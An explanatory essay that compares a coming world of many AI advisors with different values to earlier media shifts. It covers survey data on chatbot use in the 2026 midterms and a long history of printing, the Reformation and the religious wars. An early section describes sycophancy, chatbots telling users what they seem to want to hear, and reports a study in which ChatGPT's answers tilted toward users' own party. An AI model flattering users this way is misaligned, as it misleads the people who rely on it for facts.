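# What past multiplications of authoritative voices suggest about a world of many AI advisors

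## What are AI advisors with different values, and why compare them with older media?

An AI advisor is an AI system that people ask what is true or what to do. Familiar examples are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) found that about half of American adults use a chatbot. People ask chatbots about cooking, health and, in growing numbers, politics. The companies that make these systems differ in their values, as do their owners and users, so two advisors may answer the same question differently. Advisors that differ for this reason are value-differentiated.

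AI advisors are too new for anyone to have seen what happens to agreement when every group has its own. But several earlier media multiplied the voices that claim authority, and historians and economists have studied what followed. Some who have read that history expect AI to divide people as print did, some expect it to draw them together as the broadcasting networks did, and others think the old cases are weak evidence about AI.

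An epistemic authority is a person, institution or system whose word others accept as a reason to believe something. For example, most customers will avoid taking two medicines together if a pharmacist advises against it, without looking into the chemistry. An arbiter is an institution or procedure that people on different sides accept, or have to accept, as the judge of rival claims. For example, a court can decide where the fence between two neighbours should run, and the loser must move it even if he thinks the ruling is wrong.

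Entry cost is what it takes to become a producer in a medium. Starting a neighbourhood newsletter takes only a laptop, while starting a neighbourhood radio station takes a transmitter and usually a licence.

Polarization comes in two kinds. In factual polarization, groups move apart in what they believe to be true. For example, half a family may become sure that crime in their city is rising while the other half becomes sure that it is falling. In affective polarization, groups come to dislike or distrust each other more, whether or not they disagree about facts. A family may stop eating together over politics even though they all agree about the crime rate.

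### Where an advisor's values come from

An AI advisor's values come from several stages of its making and use, rather than being written in one by one. The first source is the training text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a statistical model of an enormous amount of human writing. The developer breaks the text into words and has the model estimate which words tend to follow which. In the process, the model picks up opinions and assumptions from the text as well as grammar. It is most accurate about what is common in the text and least accurate about what is rare, so it probably gives a faint or distorted version of views that few people have written down.

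In the next stage, post-training, feedback shapes how the model answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Farrell and colleagues put the number of raters in the tens of thousands. What counts as a good answer about abortion or gun control then depends on who the raters are and what guidance the company gave them. Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

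The maker's written instructions are a more deliberate source. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's "model spec" set out how each company wants its models to behave. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, point out that an AI system's character depends partly on the scaffolding around the trained model, including filters that block some outputs and the system prompt, a text that the operator places before the conversation. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, even for a model that somebody else trained.

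AI therefore has two entry costs. Training a leading model is very expensive, and MacAskill and Davidson expect only a handful of leading companies. Many more firms can afford to build products on those models and give them their own characters, though the companies that trained the models decide how far those products may depart from the models' original behavior.

The last source is the user. Personalization means one AI system answers differently according to what it knows or infers about the person asking, and sometimes the person tells it directly. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and then worked through the Senate race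 issue by issue. He also called the chatbot "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such a user may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

Users don't have to announce anything, however. ChatGPT has a memory feature that draws on earlier conversations, so a remark about a job or a church in March can affect an answer about a candidate in October.

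### From different values to different facts

Two AI advisors with different values could agree on all the facts and disagree only about what to do, but in practice a difference in values easily leads to different accounts of the facts.

Suppose two AI advisors have the same evidence about a country's tariffs: some factories have hired workers, and some prices have gone up. The makers of one advisor care most about industrial jobs, and the makers of the other care most about household budgets. If a user asks whether the tariffs were worth it, the advisors disagree, and the disagreement is clearly about values. If a user asks the more open question "How have the tariffs affected the country?", a short answer has to leave things out. One advisor starts with the factories and gives prices half a sentence, while the other does the reverse. Neither answer contains a falsehood, but after a year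 of such answers, the two groups of users may well disagree about whether the tariffs raised prices, which is a question of fact.

Researchers at Princeton studied that question in ChatGPT in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, and found a weak version of the effect within a single chatbot. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races sent political questions through their own accounts, asking each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the political slant of every answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican). The models were not told which answers had drawn on memory.

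With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, which is about a tenth of a point on that scale. Individual answers could move much further. One Democrat in Michigan, whose main concern was the protection of democracy, received a neutral answer when ChatGPT could not use its memory. When it could, the answer scored −3, the most Democratic rating possible. Only 2 of the 576 answers to questions asking whom to vote for gave outright advice. The tilt seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone.

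These are preliminary results from a small group of volunteers. The design is still good because it compares answers to the same question from the same account, so a rater's own political lean should largely cancel out.

Users who push can get firmer advice than that. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep a Republican from winning a place in the Los Angeles mayoral race and asked Claude for strategic options. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a member of the City Council.

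In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults, 54% said political division comes mainly from different beliefs about how to address the country's problems, and 43% said it comes mainly from relying on different facts.

### How many people ask

Estimates of how many US adults use AI for election information run from 8% to 40%. The low figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a report by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a regional news site's account of the survey, reports that 76% of those users looked for candidates' positions and 40%, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The 71% who used a chatbot to check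 things they had heard or read elsewhere are more striking, because they were already using it to judge other sources.

The 40% comes from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Algorithms+Elections Project, which compares the two numbers, attributes the gap to "how you ask", and other surveys support this explanation. Pew asked people what they were doing about one particular election. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked about politics in general, and 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves, so up to 44% had done so at some time. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. The pollster, Change Research, recruited respondents through digital advertisements and text messages, which may well reach more chatbot users than Pew's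 randomly selected panel does.

Pew's estimates of how many Americans get news from AI chatbots depend heavily on the answers respondents can choose. In February 2026, Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever used the tools to get news, and those who said yes made up 13% of all adults (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Half a year earlier, when respondents could pick "rarely", 2% said they got news this way often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, or 25% in all (Pew Research Center, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*). The drop from 25% to 13% is almost certainly an effect of wording, since Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that the share has risen since 2025.

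Survey questions about chatbots also miss what may be the largest channel for AI advice, the AI-written summaries that search engines now place above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes, up from 65% a year before. AP-NORC found that when people see news about the midterms and want to know if it is true, 37% go first to an internet search and 4% to a chatbot. Someone who checks a rumour with a search engine may thus rely on a language model's answer and still truthfully tell a pollster that they never use chatbots.

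Use outside the United States is of the same order. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and 1% call AI their main source. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Use is higher at the political extremes, at 16% among the very left-wing and 15% among the very right-wing, which the Reuters Institute attributes to their greater interest in news.

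People who come across chatbots do not necessarily trust them yet. In an AP-NORC poll, chatbots were the least trusted of fifteen sources of information about the government, with 7% of adults trusting them a great deal or quite a bit and 71% only a little or not at all. Haner found that 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes. In the Reuters Institute's data, however, 44% of chatbot users trust the news chatbots give, compared with 17% of non-users. Different groups also do not yet each have their own chatbot, since ChatGPT reaches 44% of American adults, Grok 8% and Claude 6%.

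### The older media

AI advisors can be compared with older media because of what they do for people. Farrell and colleagues class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which rearrange information that others have gathered and let people use it. They present this as a correction to the idea that AI models are intelligent agents, but the comparison doesn't depend on rejecting that idea. An AI system may act on its own and still resemble a pamphlet or a news bulletin in the way that matters here, which is that people accept claims from it that they have not checked. One difference is that a press prints the same page for every reader, while a chatbot composes a new answer for each.

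Three episodes offer the closest parallels:

- **Printing in the Reformation**, the religious upheaval that began with Martin Luther's protest in 1517. It is the clearest case of a new medium spreading challenges to a single, long-established authority. It also lies far enough back for historians to follow the whole course, through the wars of religion and beyond.
- **Early radio**, from the 1920s, with television after it. Licences and costly equipment kept the number of broadcasters small, so radio shows what happens when a few voices reach almost everyone. Signals also reached some places and missed others, which lets economists compare the two.
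- **The early internet and social media**, from the 1990s. Here entry cost fell almost to nothing. This is also the only one of the three episodes for which researchers have run large experiments on the people living through it.

Three outcomes matter in each case: factual and affective polarization; conflict, including war; and the rise of new arbiters. The last is the easiest to overlook because it tends to come late. Farrell and colleagues name editors, peer review and libel law among the institutions that came to temper print. They stress that people inside and outside the trade had to work for these institutions and then keep revising them.

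## Did printing break up religious authority in Europe?

Before printing, the Catholic Church was the single arbiter of Christian doctrine in western Europe. A priest unsure about a point of belief could ask his bishop, the bishop could consult university theologians, and a hard case could go to the pope or a general council of bishops. Ordinary people had little basis for disputing the answer, because most knew the Bible only from Latin readings and what their priest told them. The Church did have internal disputes, and between 1378 and 1417 two and then three men claimed to be pope at the same time. But they all claimed to lead the same church, and nearly everyone accepted the choice of the council that settled the matter.

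Some people did reject the church's teaching, but their movements stayed regional. John Wycliffe, an Oxford theologian who died in 1384, taught that the Bible ranked above the pope, and his followers in England, the Lollards, copied an English translation by hand. Bishops hunted down the copies and their owners, and the Lollards shrank to scattered groups that met in private. In Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, the preacher Jan Hus took up many of Wycliffe's ideas, and a church council at Constance had him burned at the stake in 1415. His followers, the Hussites, beat several crusading armies and won the right to worship partly in their own way, but few people outside the Czech lands joined them.

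Hand copying is part of the reason the Lollard and Hussite movements spread less widely than Martin Luther's. Wycliffe's Latin works reached Prague in manuscript, so ideas could cross Europe without a press, but they travelled from scholar to scholar. For other readers, the Lollards wrote in English and the Hussites mostly in Czech, languages few foreigners could read. Luther also had an advantage unrelated to printing. He wrote for speakers of German, who lived in hundreds of small states, and no single ruler could silence him in all of them.

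### Cheap books and short pamphlets

Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz in about 1450. *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), an early draft by the economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, illustrates how the press cut costs. In the 1480s a good scribe could charge one florin to copy twenty pages. The Ripoli press in Italy spent three florins setting twenty pages of Plato in type, and printed almost 1,000 copies. Paper cost extra, but the labour of writing out the text, once a large part of the price of any book, came to almost nothing per copy.

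By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had made in the previous thousand years (Rubin 2012, *Printing and Protestants*). *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and van Zanden 2009), as quoted by Our World in Data, estimates that western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century. Writing for the LSE's business blog, Dittmar and Seabold estimate that book prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a century, or about 90% every hundred years. Part of that fall came from plainer books, and the prices of books with similar content and format fell by 1.7% a year, or a little over 80% every hundred years.

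Little of this early output challenged the church. Most of the books printed before 1500 were religious works in Latin, and the church was one of the printers' best customers. It ordered service books, papal decrees and indulgences, certificates that promised buyers reduced punishment for their sins. Printers had been working in Europe for more than sixty years when Luther, a friar who taught theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, issued his Ninety-Five Theses against the abuse of indulgences in October 1517.

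Luther's protest spread quickly. *Rethinking "Distance From"* (Zhao, 2023) traces it through the surviving editions. By the end of 1517, printers had issued his writings in Wittenberg, Leipzig, Nuremberg, Landshut and Basel, which lay near the far border of the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of states that covered most of German-speaking Europe. By January 1518, theologians in Rome were examining the theses. Luther's thirty publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, according to Rubin.

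The usual format was the pamphlet, a booklet of about eight pages that was cheap to buy and easy to hide. Historians whom Zhao cites estimate that printers produced about ten million copies between 1518 and 1530. Zhao found 904 editions by Luther from the years up to 1530 in a sample of about 5,000 pamphlet editions compiled by the historian Hans-Joachim Köhler. The Luther editions came from 31 cities, and 86.5% were in German. Nearly half were printed more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg, about as far away as Cologne or Augsburg.

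Hardly any of those distant copies came from Wittenberg. Carting paper across Germany was expensive and nobody owned a copyright, so a printer who got hold of one copy set the text again and sold it locally. Zhao compared when the same title appeared within 400 kilometres of Wittenberg and farther away, and found an average gap of about a month. A bishop who wanted to stop a Lollard book could look for the few people who owned it, but to stop a Luther pamphlet he would have had to reach every town with a press, and many of those towns had a different ruler.

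### Did a press make a city Protestant?

Many historians have concluded that print made the Reformation possible. The University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?* quotes A. G. Dickens, who called Lutheranism "from the first a child of the printed book". But Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, whose history of the book celebrates the press, thought that thesis "ridiculous". *Print and the Reformation*, an article for the five-hundredth anniversary of Luther's protest, says the natural affinity of print and Protestantism is "far more often assumed than demonstrated".

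Rubin, an economist, tried to demonstrate this with data on 756 cities in central and western Europe, recording whether each had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. By 1600, 30% of the cities with an early press were Protestant, compared with 35% of those without one, the opposite of what Dickens's view would suggest. But printers had settled in large cities and in the seats of bishops and universities, where the Catholic Church was often strong, so this simple comparison is biased against the press. Rubin controlled for these differences and for each city's wealth, trade links, region and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, the two main centres of reform. He could not control for traits that nobody recorded, such as how many townspeople could read before printing arrived.

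Economists deal with this problem by looking for an instrument, something that affects the suspected cause and can affect the result only through that cause. Suppose a researcher wants to know if owning a piano makes children better at mathematics. Comparing families with and without pianos proves little, because families who buy pianos may be richer or more ambitious. But suppose a piano factory sells off slightly damaged pianos to people who live nearby. Distance from the factory can then serve as the instrument. If children near the factory do better at mathematics than children far away, and living there could not help them in any other way, then the pianos are probably the reason.

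In Rubin's study, Mainz corresponds to the factory. The recipe for casting metal type was a trade secret. Dittmar explains in a VoxEU column that most of the early master printers had learned it from Gutenberg's circle in Mainz or from former apprentices there. Cities close to Mainz therefore tended to get a press sooner. In Rubin's data, doubling the distance from Mainz lowered a city's chance of having a press by 1500 by about 13 percentage points. The table gives his estimates of how much more likely a city with an early press was to be Protestant, in percentage points.

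| Method | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for recorded differences between cities | 0.1 (indistinguishable from zero) | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| Using distance from Mainz as the instrument | 52.1 | 43.6 | 28.7 |

The published version of *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) gives the result as "at minimum 29 percentage points" by 1600. That sounds too confident, because the margin of error around the 1600 figure in the working paper runs from about 1 point to about 56.

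The jump between the two rows, from nothing to 52 points, also needs explaining. Rubin's explanation is that presses went to places where the church was strong, which hid their effect until he used the instrument. This is plausible, but the jump may also reflect something besides printing that varied with distance from Mainz. Rubin checked for this and found that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had a bishop, governed themselves or lay on water, but he could only check traits that somebody had recorded.

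Zhao has two objections, the first of them historical. By 1480 more than 120 cities in what are now twelve countries had a press, so it is hard to see why distance from Mainz should still have kept printers away by 1500.

The second, more worrying objection is statistical. Religion in Germany was clustered in large regions, as was almost everything else about the country, so distance from nearly any point on the map will correlate with something. Zhao took an existing study in which closeness to Wittenberg predicted Protestantism and replaced Wittenberg with each of 25 other places in turn. Closeness to 24 of them also predicted Protestantism, including Rome and Vienna, home of the Catholic Habsburgs. In a simulation with an invented map, where distance from one random point fully determined the outcome, distance from a different random point was still statistically significant 94% of the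 time.

None of this overturns Rubin's result, because Zhao ran the swap on Wittenberg and not on Mainz, and Rubin's tests control for region. But it does give us less reason to trust the size of the effect Rubin found. Technical skill may also have contributed to both printing and the Reformation. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2019), in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, found that towns that adopted public mechanical clocks early were also more likely to adopt presses early, probably because both machines required similar know-how. Towns with many skilled craftsmen may also have been more open to new religious ideas. The evidence supports a real effect of printing on the early Reformation, but its size is uncertain, and it faded as presses spread and rulers took sides.

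### Rival printers and Luther's own contacts

Many cities with a press stayed Catholic, including Cologne, whose printers put out 591 editions in the 1490s, more than any other German-speaking city except Leipzig. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) studied how many printers each city had and whether they competed. They used data on printing across Europe from 1454 to 1600 and classified religious works as Protestant or Catholic by the wording of their long titles. They found that Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers were already competing just before Luther's protest. The cities where these ideas spread most were also more likely to pass laws setting up public schools and poor relief.

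Competing printers might have gathered in lively, open-minded cities. To get around this, Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths as an instrument for competition. Printers in the same town often agreed to limit competition, and a death could end such an agreement, leave the heirs with a weakened firm and let newcomers in. The timing of a printer's death has little to do with the religious mood of his town, so it is a better instrument than distance, although a death could affect local printing in ways other than through competition.

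Competition mattered because printers had to sell. Each additional firm in a city cut book prices there by about 25%, as Dittmar and Seabold wrote for the LSE, and printers who could not compete on price alone looked for something different to offer. Sales often mattered more to them than their own beliefs. The 2017 draft reports that all five major firms in Strasbourg printed Protestant works, including the one run by Johann Grüninger, a committed Catholic, and that Johan Knappe of Erfurt printed both Luther and the papal decree condemning him. A printer with no rivals had more to lose, because the city council that gave him steady official work could also encourage a competitor to move in. CORDIS's *Printing money*, a European Commission account of Dittmar's research, describes Cologne as a place where a few publishers dominated and new ideas came under tighter control.

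Luther also tried to persuade people directly. Becker, Hsiao and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations*, traced his letters, his journeys and the home towns of Wittenberg's students. A press release on the study, idw's *Luther's network of relationships was crucial to the early spread of the Reformation* (2025), reports that 50% of the cities Luther visited were Protestant by 1530, compared with 16% of those he did not visit. The figure was 38% for towns that sent students to Wittenberg and 7% for the rest.

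These raw gaps exaggerate Luther's personal influence, because he was more likely to visit towns that already liked him. Monash University's *This social network changed the world as we know it* reports the researchers' view that Luther's contacts alone cannot be the main explanation, since too many towns would have had to convert because of him. In their simulations, the early breakthrough needed both his personal ties and the trade routes along which ideas passed from town to town. The same team later studied the influence of Erasmus, the Dutch scholar who criticized the church's abuses but refused to leave it. Becker, Pfaff and colleagues (2023), in *Competing social influence in contested diffusion*, found that his rival influence held reform back only after reform had begun to spread.

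### Seeing contradictions side by side

None of these studies shows why cheaper texts should make anyone doubt the church. The best-known answer comes from the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). In the age of manuscripts, a scholar often had to travel to see a book, and no two copies were quite alike. If two respected authors disagreed, or one contradicted himself, readers could blame a careless copyist. Printing made that harder, because a scholar could own dozens of texts, compare them side by side, and write to a colleague in another city about the same line on the same page. A reader who saw the authorities disagree had to pick one, go back to an older source, or decide that neither was reliable.

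The exposure of one forgery partly supports the argument. For centuries popes had backed their claim to rule territory with the Donation of Constantine, a document in which the Roman emperor supposedly handed power over the West to the pope. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed from its Latin that it was written long after Constantine's death. But his essay made little difference for almost eighty years, until the German knight Ulrich von Hutten had it printed. Luther read that edition in 1520, and it hardened his suspicion that the pope was the Antichrist. Valla didn't need a press to expose the forgery, but it took print to reach people who were ready to act on his findings.

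Print was less dependable than Eisenstein's account suggests. The historian Adrian Johns argued that early printed books varied a good deal, and that readers had to learn which ones to trust. Zhao notes that printers elsewhere often falsely named Wittenberg on title pages as the place of printing, so a buyer could not be sure where a pamphlet had come from.

The bigger difficulty is that few people could read well enough to compare anything. German History in Documents and Images' *Centers of Catholic and Protestant Printing (16th century)* reports that only a small percentage of the population was fully literate. Pedlars called out the titles of their broadsheets, somebody in the crowd read the text aloud, and woodcuts mocked the pope for those who could not follow the words. Luther also wrote hymns in German, which people could learn by ear. The historian Robert Scribner argued that reforming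 ideas spread mostly by word of mouth, in sermons and conversation.

Eisenstein's mechanism therefore probably worked on a small group. Rubin describes how the Reformation usually took hold in a city when a few learned priests and scholars read Luther or the Zürich reformer Huldrych Zwingli, then preached what they had read from pulpits they already held. Most of their listeners never compared two books. They heard a priest they knew say that the church was wrong, and had to decide whether to believe him. Print supplied the arguments, and the preachers gave them a credibility that an anonymous pamphlet lacked. Eisenstein's second point fits this account better. She observed that print let people give "silent adherence" to a cause that nobody in their own parish was preaching, so a lone sympathizer in a small town could feel part of a large movement.

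The spread of the Reformation also depended on rulers. Zhao counts at least 778 editions of Luther's pamphlets from 27 cities by around 1525, when the first territories officially turned Protestant. Nearly every ruler had access to the ideas by then, so access cannot explain why some converted and others refused. A prince who broke with Rome could take over church land and appoint his own clergy. Free imperial cities, which answered to the emperor rather than a local prince, had more freedom to choose, and 50 of the 65 accepted the Reformation at least for a time.

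Leipzig, unlike Cologne, became Protestant, but only after a change of ruler. It printed more books in the 1490s than any other German-speaking city and lies about 65 kilometres from Wittenberg, yet it was still Catholic in 1530 because its duke detested Luther. He died in 1539, and the city became Protestant under his Lutheran brother. In Austria, many cities had adopted the Reformation by 1560, but most returned to Catholicism under pressure from their rulers.

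### Several churches in place of one

Europe ended up with a handful of large churches, each with its own creed, officials and approved books, and the press helped to build them. If print had only freed readers to judge for themselves, there might have been many more doctrines.

The language of books changed first. In the early years of printing almost all books were in Latin, but by the late 1500s both popular and scholarly works were appearing in local languages. The economists Binzel, Link and Ramachandran found that printing in the vernacular rose sharply after 1517, in Catholic cities as well as Protestant ones. Printers wanted one version of a language that would sell over a wide area. When Luther's German New Testament reached Basel, the printer Adam Petri added a glossary of words that local people did not know. Over the following generations readers learned the words, and by the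 early seventeenth century printers in northern Germany had stopped issuing Bibles in Low German, the language most of their customers spoke at home.

Doctrine followed a similar course. After inspecting parishes in Saxony, Luther complained that many villagers knew nothing of Christian teaching and that some pastors were hardly fit to teach it. In 1529 he published the Small Catechism, a short book of questions with fixed answers for children and servants to learn by heart. The Jesuit Peter Canisius published a Catholic catechism in 1555, the Calvinists of Heidelberg published theirs in 1563, and Rome issued an official one for priests in 1566. Children two hundred kilometres apart now recited the same sentences. Before printing, a bishop could hardly have arranged that, because each copy took a scribe days to write and might differ from the last.

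Governments used the press in the same way. Protestant princes and city councils had church ordinances printed that set out the order of service, pastors' duties and how schools were run, and they sent inspectors to check that parishes obeyed. Catholic rulers caught up. In Rubin's count of German religious pamphlets from 1560 to 1600, the most productive city was Ingolstadt, a Catholic university town in Bavaria, with 102, compared with 22 for Wittenberg. The data come from the Bavarian State Library, which may well hold more from its own region, but even so, the press was plainly no longer just a Protestant tool.

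Some religious groups found printers but had no ruler to support them. One was the Anabaptists, who believed that only adults who had chosen the faith should be baptized. Most of them also wanted a church independent of the state. Their printers often cared more about sales than about baptism. Catholic and Protestant governments both outlawed the Anabaptists, and the survivors lived in small, scattered communities, much as the Lollards had before printing.

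In 1555, after a first round of religious war, the Peace of Augsburg made it imperial law that each prince could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who disagreed with the choice had the right to sell their property and move.

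## Did the spread of rival voices cause the wars of religion?

The Peace of Augsburg kept most Catholics and Lutherans in the Holy Roman Empire from open war for more than sixty years, but elsewhere the fighting had hardly begun when the peace was signed. Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, counted 424 battles from 1522 to 1654 in wars between Christian denominations, about nine in ten of them between 1550 and 1650. The best-known wars are listed below with rough death tolls.

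| War | Dates | Main sides | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmalkaldic War | 1546–47 | Emperor Charles V against a league of Lutheran princes and towns | No reliable total, but far fewer than in the others |
| French wars of religion | 1562–98 | Catholics against Protestants, with the crown shifting between them | 2 to 4 million |
| Dutch revolt | 1568–1648 | Dutch provinces against their Spanish king | Several hundred thousand |
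| Thirty Years' War | 1618–48 | The emperor and his Catholic allies against Protestant princes, Denmark, Sweden and Catholic France | 4.5 to 8 million |
| English civil wars | 1642–51 | King against Parliament | About 200,000 in England and Wales, and more in Ireland |

Hunger and disease killed far more people than soldiers did, because armies ate the food they found and carried typhus and plague from town to town. Nobody counted the dead at the time, so historians estimate the totals from parish registers and tax lists, and their estimates for the same war can differ by a factor of two.

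Cheap print was not enough to start a religious war, though many people trace these deaths back to Gutenberg. *Are you there Grok?*, an essay on AI in The Argument, is typical in saying that in the centuries after the press appeared, "millions of people died in religious conflicts". But printers had worked in the empire for almost a century before the Schmalkaldic War, and Venice, the leading centre of printing in 1500, never had a religious war at home. Cheap print may still have made some wars more likely, or larger.

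### Pamphlets and civil war in England

England can be studied most closely because, from 1640 to 1661, the London bookseller George Thomason tried to get a copy of everything the city's printers published. Lancaster University puts his collection at over 22,000 documents, including more than 7,000 newsbooks, the forerunners of newspapers.

Before 1641 the crown controlled printing together with the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers. Officials had to license a text before anyone could print it. The guild hunted for illegal presses, and in return its members had the trade largely to themselves. Two royal courts, Star Chamber and High Commission, punished offenders. In 1637 Star Chamber sentenced Henry Burton, a clergyman who had attacked the bishops in print, to have his ears cut off.

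Parliament abolished both courts in July 1641 to stop the king from jailing his opponents, and press control ended as a side effect. The act, reproduced in *Abolition of the Star Chamber*, opens with Magna Carta's ban on imprisonment without lawful judgment. Just over 600 titles a year survive from the 1630s and 848 from 1640, according to a history quoted on the blog Far Outliers (2023). Clegg (2009), in *The end of censorship*, gives 2,177 for 1641 and 4,188 for 1642, a total that English printers did not reach again until the eighteenth century.

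Thomason's collecting may account for part of this boom, since cheap pamphlets survive only if somebody keeps them. But excluding the titles in his collection, 721 from 1641 and 2,134 from 1642, still leaves 1,456 and 2,054, far more than in any year of the 1630s.

The historian Christopher Hill, in *The printing explosion 1640-1660*, wrote that anyone could now get into print who convinced a printer "that there was money in his or her idea". Craftsmen who preached without training published their views, and so did women. Some writers doubted that hell existed, and others rejected the Trinity or marriage in church. Many of these ideas had already passed by word of mouth among small groups for generations. Printers had mixed reasons for publishing them. *John Hammond and the Explosion of Print in 1641* describes a stationer who had both commercial and political motives.

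Press control in England collapsed about a year before war began between king and Parliament in August 1642, but the king's authority had broken down before that. In 1637 Charles I ordered the Scottish church to use a new prayer book that many Scots thought close to Catholicism. Congregations rioted, and the Scots raised an army and fought the king in 1639 and 1640. They also sent printed appeals into England, but they won by force. Charles ran out of money and had to call Parliament, which he had avoided for eleven years. Parliament then abolished the courts that had controlled printers, and pamphlets multiplied.

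Once the boom in printing was under way, it probably made the crisis worse. In October 1641 Catholics in Ireland rose against the Protestant settlers there, and London printers put out one report of massacre after another. English writers soon claimed that well over 100,000 Protestants had died. Modern estimates are closer to 4,000 killed, with several thousand more dying of cold and hunger. Parliament needed an army to put down the rising but did not trust Charles to command it, and the two sides went to war after months of quarrelling over who controlled the troops. Readers who believed the larger figure had a strong reason to fear a king they already suspected of favouring Catholics.

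Clegg notes that the bibliographers D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert doubt that the end of licensing explains the rise in titles. If they are right, people bought pamphlets mainly because they wanted news of a crisis, and the boom and the war had the same cause. Parliament also quickly tried to regain control of the press. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 2009) describes how by 1642 it was rebuilding the old partnership with the Stationers in its own interest. Parliament restored licensing in 1643, but the war went on for years.

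### Were they wars about religion?

Scotland's quarrel was about worship and about whether a king in London could give orders to a Scottish church. Nearly every war in the table mixed religion and politics in this way, and people at the time already argued over which mattered more.

The case that religion caused the wars is strong for France. In *Were the French Wars of Religion Really Wars of Religion?*, Benedict (2016) divides the fighting into eight civil wars and shows that, for about two thirds of the period, the main question was how much freedom Protestants should have to worship. Armed bands of Catholics and Protestants were already clashing in the south-east in 1560, two years before the first formal war. Rivalry between noble families explains less than historians once thought. The heads of the Guise and Montmorency families had been rivals at court, but in 1562 they joined forces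 against the Protestants. The Protestant leaders were younger or lesser members of families whose heads fought on the Catholic side. Massacres did not cluster in years when bread was expensive, and the two faiths did not correspond to two economic classes.

Rulers sometimes hid religious aims behind political ones. In June 1546 Charles V told his sister that he would attack two Protestant princes on the pretext that they had broken the peace by acting against a Catholic duke. He wrote that the pretext would not hide for long "that this is a matter of religion", but that for the moment it would divide his enemies. Nexon's *The Struggle for Power in Early Modern Europe* (2009) opens with this letter because political scientists usually suspect leaders of using religion to hide political aims. The historian Konrad Repgen, however, doubts that Charles was admitting to a mere pretext.

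Nexon's own explanation starts with how states were built. Most Europeans lived in composite states, collections of territories that one family had gathered by marriage, inheritance and conquest. Charles V ruled Spain, the Low Countries, Austria and parts of Italy, and each had its own laws, taxes and privileges. Revolts were frequent but rarely spread. A weaver in Ghent who hated a new tax had no ties to a farmer in Castile and little in common with the nobles of his own province. A ruler could buy off the nobles while he crushed the weavers.

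Shared faith removed these barriers. It united nobles with townspeople and one province with another, and it gave rebels foreign allies who would send money or soldiers. Religion also made ordinary disputes harder to settle, because people who might compromise over a tax would not compromise over their salvation. Yet Nexon calls religious disagreement neither necessary nor sufficient for such rebellions. The Catalans and the Portuguese both rose against their Spanish king in 1640, and religion was at most an indirect cause. Every major war of religion also involved taxes, local rights, a disputed succession or factions at court.

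Print fits into Nexon's account as one way distant people found a common cause. The clearest example is the German Peasants' War of 1524–25. Earlier peasant revolts were common but usually stayed within one lord's lands. In early 1525 rebels in Swabia, in the south-west, drew up the Twelve Articles, a list of demands that used Bible verses to argue against serfdom. Printers issued about 25 editions within a few months, and rebels far from Swabia adopted the list. The princes' armies killed perhaps 70,000 to 100,000 people, and Luther, whose writings had inspired many of the rebels, urged the princes on.

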